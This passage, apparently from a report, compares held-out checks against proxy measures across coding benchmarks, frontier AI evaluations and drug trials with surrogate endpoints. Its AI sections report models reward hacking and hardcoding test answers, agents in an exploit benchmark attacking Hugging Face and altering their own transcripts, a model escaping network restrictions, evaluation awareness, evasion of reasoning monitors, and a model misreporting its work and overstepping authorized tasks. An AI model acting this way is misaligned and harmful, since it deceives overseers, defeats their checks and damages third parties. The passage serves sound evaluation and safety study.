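Zhao and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by showing the agent some tests that combine features, while keeping the hidden suite the same. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. As with program repair, showing an agent its failures helps only if it can fix them. Adding these tests also makes the visible and hidden suites more likely to share blind spots, so a small gap is weaker evidence that the program works.

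### Hidden tests chosen at random

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found hidden tests much less useful. They took 154 hard programming contest problems and held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to 10. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could read the remaining test cases and edit the test files. The researchers compared the hidden tests with a language model judge that read each problem and the finished program and decided whether the program cheated. People then reviewed the programs that either method flagged.

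Nine of the problems had ambiguous or faulty tests. On the other 145, the three agents together wrote nine programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The reviewers classified four as honest mistakes, two as cheating and three as heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work for many inputs but don't solve the problem. A typical heuristic works out small cases by brute force and always prints 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. Three more heuristics, all by Claude Code, passed every visible and hidden test.

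The language-model judge, GPT-5, did better. On the 145 sound problems, it raised one false alarm and missed none of the 12 confirmed cases, so the hidden tests added little. But 12 is a small number of cases. Reviewers also read only a sample of the programs that no detector had flagged, so a trick that fooled every detector could have gone uncounted. Gabor and colleagues add that judges have done worse in other studies, including one that used larger codebases. A judge that is accurate on short contest programs may therefore be less accurate on a program as large as a 50,000-line compiler.

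### Why random selection finds less

The two studies disagree mainly because they chose their hidden tests differently. Suppose a problem has 30 test cases and the evaluator hides 9 of them at random. If a visible case exposes a fault, the agent sees the failure and can fix it. The hidden tests catch a fault that the visible tests missed only if every case that exposes it is among the 9 hidden ones.

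| Test cases that expose the fault | Chance that all of them are hidden |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 2% |

A fault that no case in the collection exposes escapes both the visible and the hidden tests. Holding out tests at random therefore adds little protection against ordinary faults, whether many cases expose them or none do. The *EvilGenie* results fit this pattern, since each honest program that failed the hidden tests failed exactly one.

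Random selection works much better against memorized answers. A program that contains the answers to the visible cases passes all of them but usually fails most of the hidden ones. On the sound problems, no program with memorized answers passed both sets.

Hidden tests that combine features can catch faults that no visible test exposes. Hidden tests can also cover types of input that the visible tests leave out, as Zhao and colleagues found with another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs but failed about 50 of the 299 hidden tests in *SpecBench*. Nearly all of the failures were among 61 tests that give the compiler an invalid program, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The compiler should have rejected these programs, but it accepted most of them.

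The standard suite checks only valid programs, so holding back a random third of it would not have revealed this fault. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from that suite. If the compiler passed all of those, as its record suggests, it failed about a third of the others. Zhao and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy without doing the intended task. It looks more like a gap in the suite that carried over to the compiler, since the developers were working towards tests that never checked for the fault.

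An earlier study by the same team, included in an appendix, suggests that random selection isn't always so weak. Agents spent up to 100 rounds improving programs for difficult scheduling and packing problems, and could see their scores on a limited set of cases. In 46.8% of the runs, the visible score improved but the score on the full hidden set didn't, even though the hidden cases were of the same kind. Searching repeatedly for small gains gives an agent many chances to fit the visible cases, whereas the agents in *EvilGenie* had ten minutes to solve each problem.

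In another set of tasks in the appendix, agents had to speed up a single component of an AI program, and the hidden check measured how fast a whole model trained with that component. In 73.8% of runs, the component's measured speed improved but the training speed did not. Some of these runs probably made real improvements, since a faster component can have too small an effect to speed up the whole program.

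### When a gap comes from an honest error

Zhao and colleagues treat every positive gap as reward hacking, but their results suggest that much of it is honest error. Weaker models scored almost as high as stronger ones on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden tests. The simplest explanation is that the weaker models couldn't build the harder parts of the program. This isn't conclusive, because a model that can't solve a problem honestly may also be more likely to cheat. But the team's manual review also suggests honest error, since most of the failures it found were features that didn't work together or unusual inputs that the program mishandled.

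*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a setting where cheating can be identified with certainty. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file with its answer and the file with the tests. The researchers trained models on whether the tests passed. They measured the true result with an exact arithmetic check, which they kept out of this training. If the tests pass but the arithmetic is wrong, the model must have tampered with a file.

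Only two of eight models learned to tamper when the researchers trained them this way. The researchers then trained models that hadn't learned to tamper on 15,599 example solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained tampering. After the same reinforcement learning, one of these models tampered in more than 96% of its answers. When the researchers used the true check once, to remove the bad examples before training, tampering stayed near zero and the model's true success rate reached about 78%, higher than with any other remedy they tried.

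Khalifa and colleagues also tested their models on a standard set of ordinary programming problems, with up to three visible tests per problem and the rest hidden. They point out that a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of a simple mistake, so failing the hidden tests doesn't prove cheating. They therefore had another language model read each solution and count it as cheating only if it copied answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values designed to pass them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share counted as cheating rose from 4% to 41% for one model after both stages of training. These figures are approximate, because the judging model's agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

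Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) take the same precaution in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They count a program as a hack only if it contains a known trick, passes the ordinary tests and fails a stricter evaluator that they kept out of training.

Someone who needs a working database has the same problem whether the agent cheated or made a mistake, and the hidden tests catch both. The cause matters more to the model's developers, because mistakes should become less common as models improve, but cheating may not. A developer who confuses the two could choose the wrong remedy.

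### Code that passes but that maintainers reject

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, scores agents entirely on hidden tests. Its 500 tasks come from real problems people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the project's code, and the evaluator runs tests based on the project's own fix. People often read the score as the share of real problems that an agent can solve.

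In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, checked this reading with four maintainers from three of the projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They decided whether to accept each change without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

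METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the automated ones, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the hidden tests would have been rejected.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the program, so the tests had missed real faults. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, which ordinary tests can't measure. More hidden tests might catch the missed faults, but code quality and conventions need a different check.

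The reviews probably understate what the agents could achieve in practice. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR also thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests in the agents' work, which made acceptance easier. Weak evidence suggests that acceptance rates rose more slowly than automated scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best available at their release.

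### Hidden tests that reject correct work

A hidden test can also fail a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. About 16% of the benchmark is therefore flawed even if every task outside the audit is sound. The research institute Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

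Some tests require details that an agent can't know. One task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests require a function called get_annotation. That name doesn't appear in the task, so an agent that solves the problem using any other name fails. Other tests check work that the task doesn't ask for. In one case, the original programmer fixed three problems at once, and the task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

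Three software experts had reviewed each task before it entered the benchmark, but these flaws remained. OpenAI also found that the models it examined had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the task didn't. A later release of the software had introduced that option. Because leaked solutions raise scores and faulty tests lower them, the size of each effect can't be determined from the total score alone.

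OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated process, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones. Software engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

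The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because some broken tasks have tests that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

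OpenAI sells coding models and benefits if people blame the models' failures on the tests, so it isn't an independent auditor here. But it published specific examples that outsiders can check, and it reported contamination in its own model.

The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed AI changes that had failed the hidden tests. Across 27 tasks, they found only one where the tests had rejected acceptable work. This seems to contradict the first audit, but the sample is small enough to be compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. OpenAI also checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had wrongly rejected a particular solution. The results can differ because a model can fail a badly designed test and also have written bad code.

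Faulty tests can also encourage cheating. Nine problems in *EvilGenie* had ambiguous or faulty tests. Some of these tests accepted only one of several valid answers, so an honest solution could easily fail. Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the 145 sound problems.

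## What held-back checks caught and missed in frontier AI models

A coding benchmark can include a reference program and a second set of tests, but there is no reference program for an honest, useful and restrained chatbot. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, rely instead on evaluations before release, trials with a few users, staff who talk to the model, and reports after release. Since 2025 they have published several detailed accounts of failures that some of these checks missed.

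### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people by flattering them, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

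OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it's uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

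Three kinds of check took place before the release:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some thought the model felt slightly off.

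The A/B test was less independent than it looked, because it counted thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, which is nearly what the new reward signal measured. Both would therefore miss the same problems, and asking more users wouldn't have fixed this, just as adding voters wouldn't have fixed it in Chatbot Arena.

The update's metrics were good, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users had liked it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticized the company for trusting the metrics over its testers, which he thought was the biggest mistake. The testers were right this time, but the account doesn't include how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. Without that figure, it's hard to know how much weight a vague complaint deserves.

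Public use exposed the problem within days. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The delayed ground truth arrived quickly only because the public served as test subjects. The flattery was also crude enough for people to notice, and a smaller increase in flattery that they enjoyed might have lasted much longer.

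OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over bad behavior even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

### A trial inside the company

A year later, OpenAI tried out a model that can work alone for long periods. This time it gave access only to some of its own staff and monitored what the model did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this limited use revealed failures the existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one task, it was told to post the results only to the company's Slack. It found a gap in its restrictions and also published the results on the internet, because the benchmark's rules asked for that.

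OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that tracks a whole session and can interrupt it. The old controls had mostly checked single actions, so they could miss a harmful sequence of steps that each looked acceptable.

When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. This was a weak test, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the same kind of incident. Renewed use was a better test, and on July 20, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since restoring access and that better scores on the new evaluations had led to safer behavior in practice.

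That report covered the internal use of one model. Nine days earlier, agents in one of OpenAI's own evaluations had begun attacking another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examines why.

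The agents were trying to get a passing score from the benchmark's automatic scorer without knowing exactly how it worked. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours they had found a way to produce answers the scorer would accept. But they had read the paper on the benchmark, and it led them to believe that the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got its answer improperly. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't implemented this check. Because the agents believed it existed, they started large joint projects to deceive the scorer or learn more about it, and these projects led to the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

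In incentive theory, expecting a check can be enough to improve people's behavior, but here it led agents to look for ways to defeat the check. One likely reason is that the agents couldn't pass an impossible task by working honestly. Faulty tests seem to have had a similar effect on Codex in *EvilGenie*.

The agents also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. METR found successful alterations, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Monitors and investigators both rely on these transcripts, so tampering could weaken even a check that was not used in training.

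The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report from August, OpenAI found on July 20, four days after the disclosure, that agents in its own evaluation had probably been responsible.

### What auditors could see

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them more data after they raised questions and pointed out gaps. There was still so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

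METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a fault they hadn't been told about. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including exploiting those reward models' known flaws. Four teams then searched the model for worrying behavior without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained.

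Three of the teams found the objective. They could examine the model's internal parameters and its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer would. This suggests that access matters a great deal, although skill or luck could also explain a single failure. The planted fault also left evidence that an accidental one might not, because the training data included documents describing the reward models' flaws.

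Preparing for an outside audit can also reveal problems before the auditor starts work. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for security incidents involving its models but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts revealed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had happened about seven months earlier, in January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

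### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can spoil a check that developers have never used in training, because a model can learn from other tasks what tests usually look like. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and otherwise behaves as it does in ordinary use. Then

failure rate in tests = failure rate in use × (1 − share of tests recognized)

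If an old model fails in 10% of ordinary cases, recognizes 20% of tests and passes all the tests it recognizes, it fails 8% of tests overall. If its successor fails in 15% of ordinary cases but recognizes and passes 80% of tests, it fails only 3% overall. The successor looks safer on the tests even though it fails more often in ordinary cases, and running more tests of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong conclusion.

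One of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was a honeypot, a deliberate temptation to cheat. OpenAI took difficult ExploitGym problems and hid a second copy of the kind of answer the agent needed in the surrounding test software. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to take it in most runs, and Astra never did. But in at least half of the runs, Astra's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded. Astra may have become more honest, or it may have suspected a trap.

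OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's description of the model and its safety tests, calls this kind of reasoning metagaming, or oversight gaming if the model also acts on it in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to emphasize that it measures only metagaming in the written reasoning. A model could recognize a test without writing about it, so these counts may be too low. OpenAI also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and warned that an absence of failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

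The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got less favorable results when it tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unauthorized attack on a software supplier's code in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some tests, Astra continued after being explicitly told that anything not listed was off limits.

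OpenAI's tests had found that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during AISI's tests and the percentages measure completed attacks, which partly depend on skill. AISI also noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have affected its behavior. A model that recognizes a simulation may be more willing to break rules, so evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. AISI still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

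### Tests made from real use

One response to evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI has a new model respond to past conversations before its release, with protections for users' privacy. For coding agents, the method simulates the results of the model's actions so that mistakes can't damage a live system. OpenAI claims this made its forecasts of misbehavior more accurate and made models less likely to detect that they were being tested.

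OpenAI ran such a simulation for Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. The simulation is more relevant to everyday use than an artificial trap, but old conversations don't include the new things people will ask a stronger model to do, and a fault counts only if the monitoring detects it.

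Real conversations can also supply harder test questions. OpenAI built its current safety benchmarks from difficult cases in user conversations because earlier tests no longer separated one model from the next. It chose cases that existing models handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

In tests of deliberate attacks, the source of the attacks matters. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an automated attacker whose output was not used in training, and Astra still refused most of them. Another test used held-out attackers that adapt over several messages. OpenAI describes them as quite different from those used in training, and Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

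OpenAI's internal test for prompt injection is weaker evidence, because OpenAI used the same automated attack system, GPT-Red, for both training and testing. Prompt injections are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the rate of successful attacks fell to about an eighteenth of what it was. The improvement may be real, but the test can't show how well Astra would resist an attacker who works differently. Tests by outsiders such as Gray Swan, a company that also examined Astra, are more useful for that.

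### Reasoning traces as a reserved signal

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning traces can be far more effective than monitoring only what it does and answers. The Hugging Face investigation supports this, since METR relied on the agents' reasoning to work out their motives. OpenAI's policy is to avoid letting automated graders score these traces during reinforcement learning, so that models aren't rewarded for hiding incriminating thoughts. (Whether developers should ever train against such monitors is the dispute between MacDermott and his critics.)

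The policy is hard to follow because a developer can train on a held-out signal without intending to or knowing it. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored reasoning traces during the training of several models, including GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the traces, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and noted that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake.

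Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September, its system card for Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information and better able to control what it writes. Forkast reports that a score for this kind of control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

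OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These tests don't show that Astra evades monitors unprompted.

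Keeping graders away from the traces can't prevent every cause of this decline. Forkast reports that Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, which produces less readable traces. This design lets the model do more computation before it writes each word, so less of the work has to appear in the text. A model can also become better at controlling its writing in general, which may make its traces less informative even if no training process has ever scored them.

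Lower monitorability also makes Astra's good result on the 54,000 coding tasks harder to interpret. Suppose, hypothetically, that the monitor catches 80% of Sol's misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's. Astra would then get half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. The real monitor can also see actions, but a fall in detected failures still isn't enough to show that Astra misbehaves less. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

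### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra planned for October, because the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it went beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

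Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before a task is complete. A company that measured only completed tasks would therefore have seen a better product. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still encouraging it to push through obstacles.

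With GPT-4o, OpenAI had given the favorable numbers more weight than its testers' doubts. This time it based its decision on the unfavorable tests, before the public had access. OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful after the Hugging Face attack, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do when it had less reason for caution.

The next version may be harder to check. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model, look for the cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior. If the rewards closely resemble the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, those tests will become an absorbed check. OpenAI will then need new tests to find out whether the model has become more honest or only better at passing the old ones.

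A warning also helps only if someone responds in time. On September 20, a different OpenAI model got past its network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused other training and testing that gave its most capable models access to tools.

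### Held-out tests for automated researchers

AI systems have also started to search for ways to make other models safer. Such a system can try hundreds of methods, so it has many chances to find one that raises the score without making the model safer. In an earlier Anthropic study, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The study measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on the right answers the agents closed. NeuronFeed reports that they closed 97% of it on the original task. On held-out tasks, their best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding. With a production model, the methods gave no statistically significant improvement.

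Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, went further in separating the tests. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault there were several measurements:

- The agents optimized a combined score on three to five benchmarks but never saw the test questions. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks got a combined score of zero.
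- The agents never saw or heard of a further benchmark, which the researchers kept on an isolated part of the system.
- Petri, an automated auditor that invents new scenarios and holds conversations with the model, served as the final test.

The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods. To avoid selection bias, they didn't treat it as the final test of the method they chose.

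For all ten faults, the method with the highest optimized score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods reduced the fault in almost every comparison and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalize.

The held-out benchmarks varied in how much they could reveal. For deception, the researchers used a different dataset. For power seeking, they used other games from the collection the agents had optimized on, so this benchmark would miss any problem that the whole collection misses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the audits, and the agents were also Claude models, so the auditor and the agents may have overlooked some of the same faults.

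The check for damage to general ability was weaker still. A method failed only if a model's score on an ability test fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods all passed, even though they lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these repeats reached the top three, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

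In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But here the agent was optimizing the Petri score itself, so the 65% is not a held-out result. Measuring how much of the improvement extends beyond Petri would take a different audit.

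## Drug trials in which hard outcomes overturned surrogate measures

Drug developers have compared proxies with real outcomes for decades, while AI developers have only a few years' experience of comparing their tests with what happens after a release. Drug developers can also often check a proxy against the number of patients who died. Their proxies, called surrogate endpoints, are laboratory or imaging measures, such as cholesterol or tumor size, that a trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive. A hard outcome is a result that matters in itself, such as death or a stroke.

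Surrogates let researchers run smaller, shorter and cheaper trials, as DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* Suppose a drug raises the death rate from 5% to 7%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 2,200 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting this. If the drug also shifts a blood measure by half a standard deviation, about 63 patients per group are enough to detect that shift, often within weeks.

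### What makes a surrogate valid

A treatment's effect on a surrogate has to predict its effect on the outcome. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) calls it a common misconception that correlation with the outcome is enough. For example, smokers with nicotine-stained fingers get more lung cancer than other people, but bleaching their fingers would not lower their risk.

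The statistician Ross Prentice made this precise in 1989. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

risk of death given surrogate and treatment = risk of death given surrogate

If blood pressure met Prentice's condition for a new drug, two patients with the same blood pressure would face the same risk, whether the drug had lowered it or it had been that low all along. Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the outcome and, as *Informed decision‐making* sets out, that any effect of treatment on the surrogate change the average risk of the outcome.

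Few surrogates are likely to meet the criteria. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Testing them also requires data on the hard outcome, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary. A successful test covers only the treatment studied. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that the same marker can meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for another.

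### How a drug can improve the surrogate and raise mortality

A hypothetical disease kills 5% of patients within two years. Half of the patients have a high reading on a blood test, and their risk of death is 7%, compared with 3% for the others. The high readings cause this difference, so they account for 2 of the 5 percentage points. A new drug halves the number of patients with high readings, but it also damages the heart in a way the blood test doesn't detect, which adds 3 percentage points to every patient's risk.

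| | Patients with a high reading | Deaths with a normal reading | Deaths with a high reading | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 50% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| With the drug | 25% | 6% | 10% | 7% |

Someone who knew only the blood results would predict that mortality would fall to 4%. High readings are causally linked to mortality, and patients who have them die more often than the others in both groups. But the surrogate fails Prentice's test, because patients with the same reading have a higher risk of death if they took the drug. Even if a stronger version of the drug removed every high reading, mortality would still be 6% if it did the same damage.

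Fleming and DeMets distinguish four ways for a surrogate to fail:

- The surrogate isn't on the causal path from the disease to the outcome, like the stained fingers.
- The disease harms patients by several paths, and the drug affects only the one that runs through the surrogate.
- The drug helps by a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate is too insensitive to register the effect.
- The drug has effects of its own that are independent of the disease, as in the invented case.

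They think the last explanation is usually the most plausible, because nobody anticipates such effects or knows to look for them. Their examples come from several fields of medicine.

| Treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on the hard outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quinidine for an irregular heartbeat | Normal rhythm after a year in 50% of patients, compared with 25% without it | Deaths rose from 0.8% to 2.9% |
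| Sodium fluoride for weak bones | Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35% | 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo |
| Leucovorin added to fluorouracil for advanced bowel cancer | Tumors shrank in 23% of patients, compared with 11% | Almost no difference in survival |
| Interferon gamma for a rare immune disorder | No detectable change in the killing of bacteria | 70% fewer serious infections |

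The interferon trial shows that a surrogate can also fail to detect a benefit. Its designers first planned a placebo period too short to compare infection rates. Under that plan, they would probably have discarded an effective treatment.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are much more likely to die suddenly, so doctors reasoned that drugs which suppressed these beats would save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in December 1986 for patients with more serious rhythm problems, but doctors also prescribed them to people with mild ones. By April 1989, about 200,000 people were taking one of them, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*.

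The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which a US government institute started in June 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that each patient first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed continued in the trial, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruited by then. The researchers randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked or to a placebo. This made the trial an unusually strict test of the surrogate, which had already improved in everyone who went on to take a drug.

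After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). The trial's review board advised the investigators to stop using both drugs on April 20, 1989, and the institute announced the result five days later. The investigators had expected to continue until 1992. They kept testing a third drug, moricizine, which had then raised no concern. Later results showed that it also increased the risk of death.

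Pratt and Moye (1990) report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the companies' earlier records contained no sign of the danger, though they covered more than 3,000 patients, about four times as many as took the two drugs in CAST. One likely reason is that doctors expect some heart patients to die, so deaths on a drug look unremarkable without a comparable group who didn't take it. The placebo group in CAST had an unusually low rate of death from irregular heartbeats, about the same as earlier trials had found in patients without the extra beats. Doctors who compared deaths on the drugs with the higher rate they expected would therefore have underestimated the danger.

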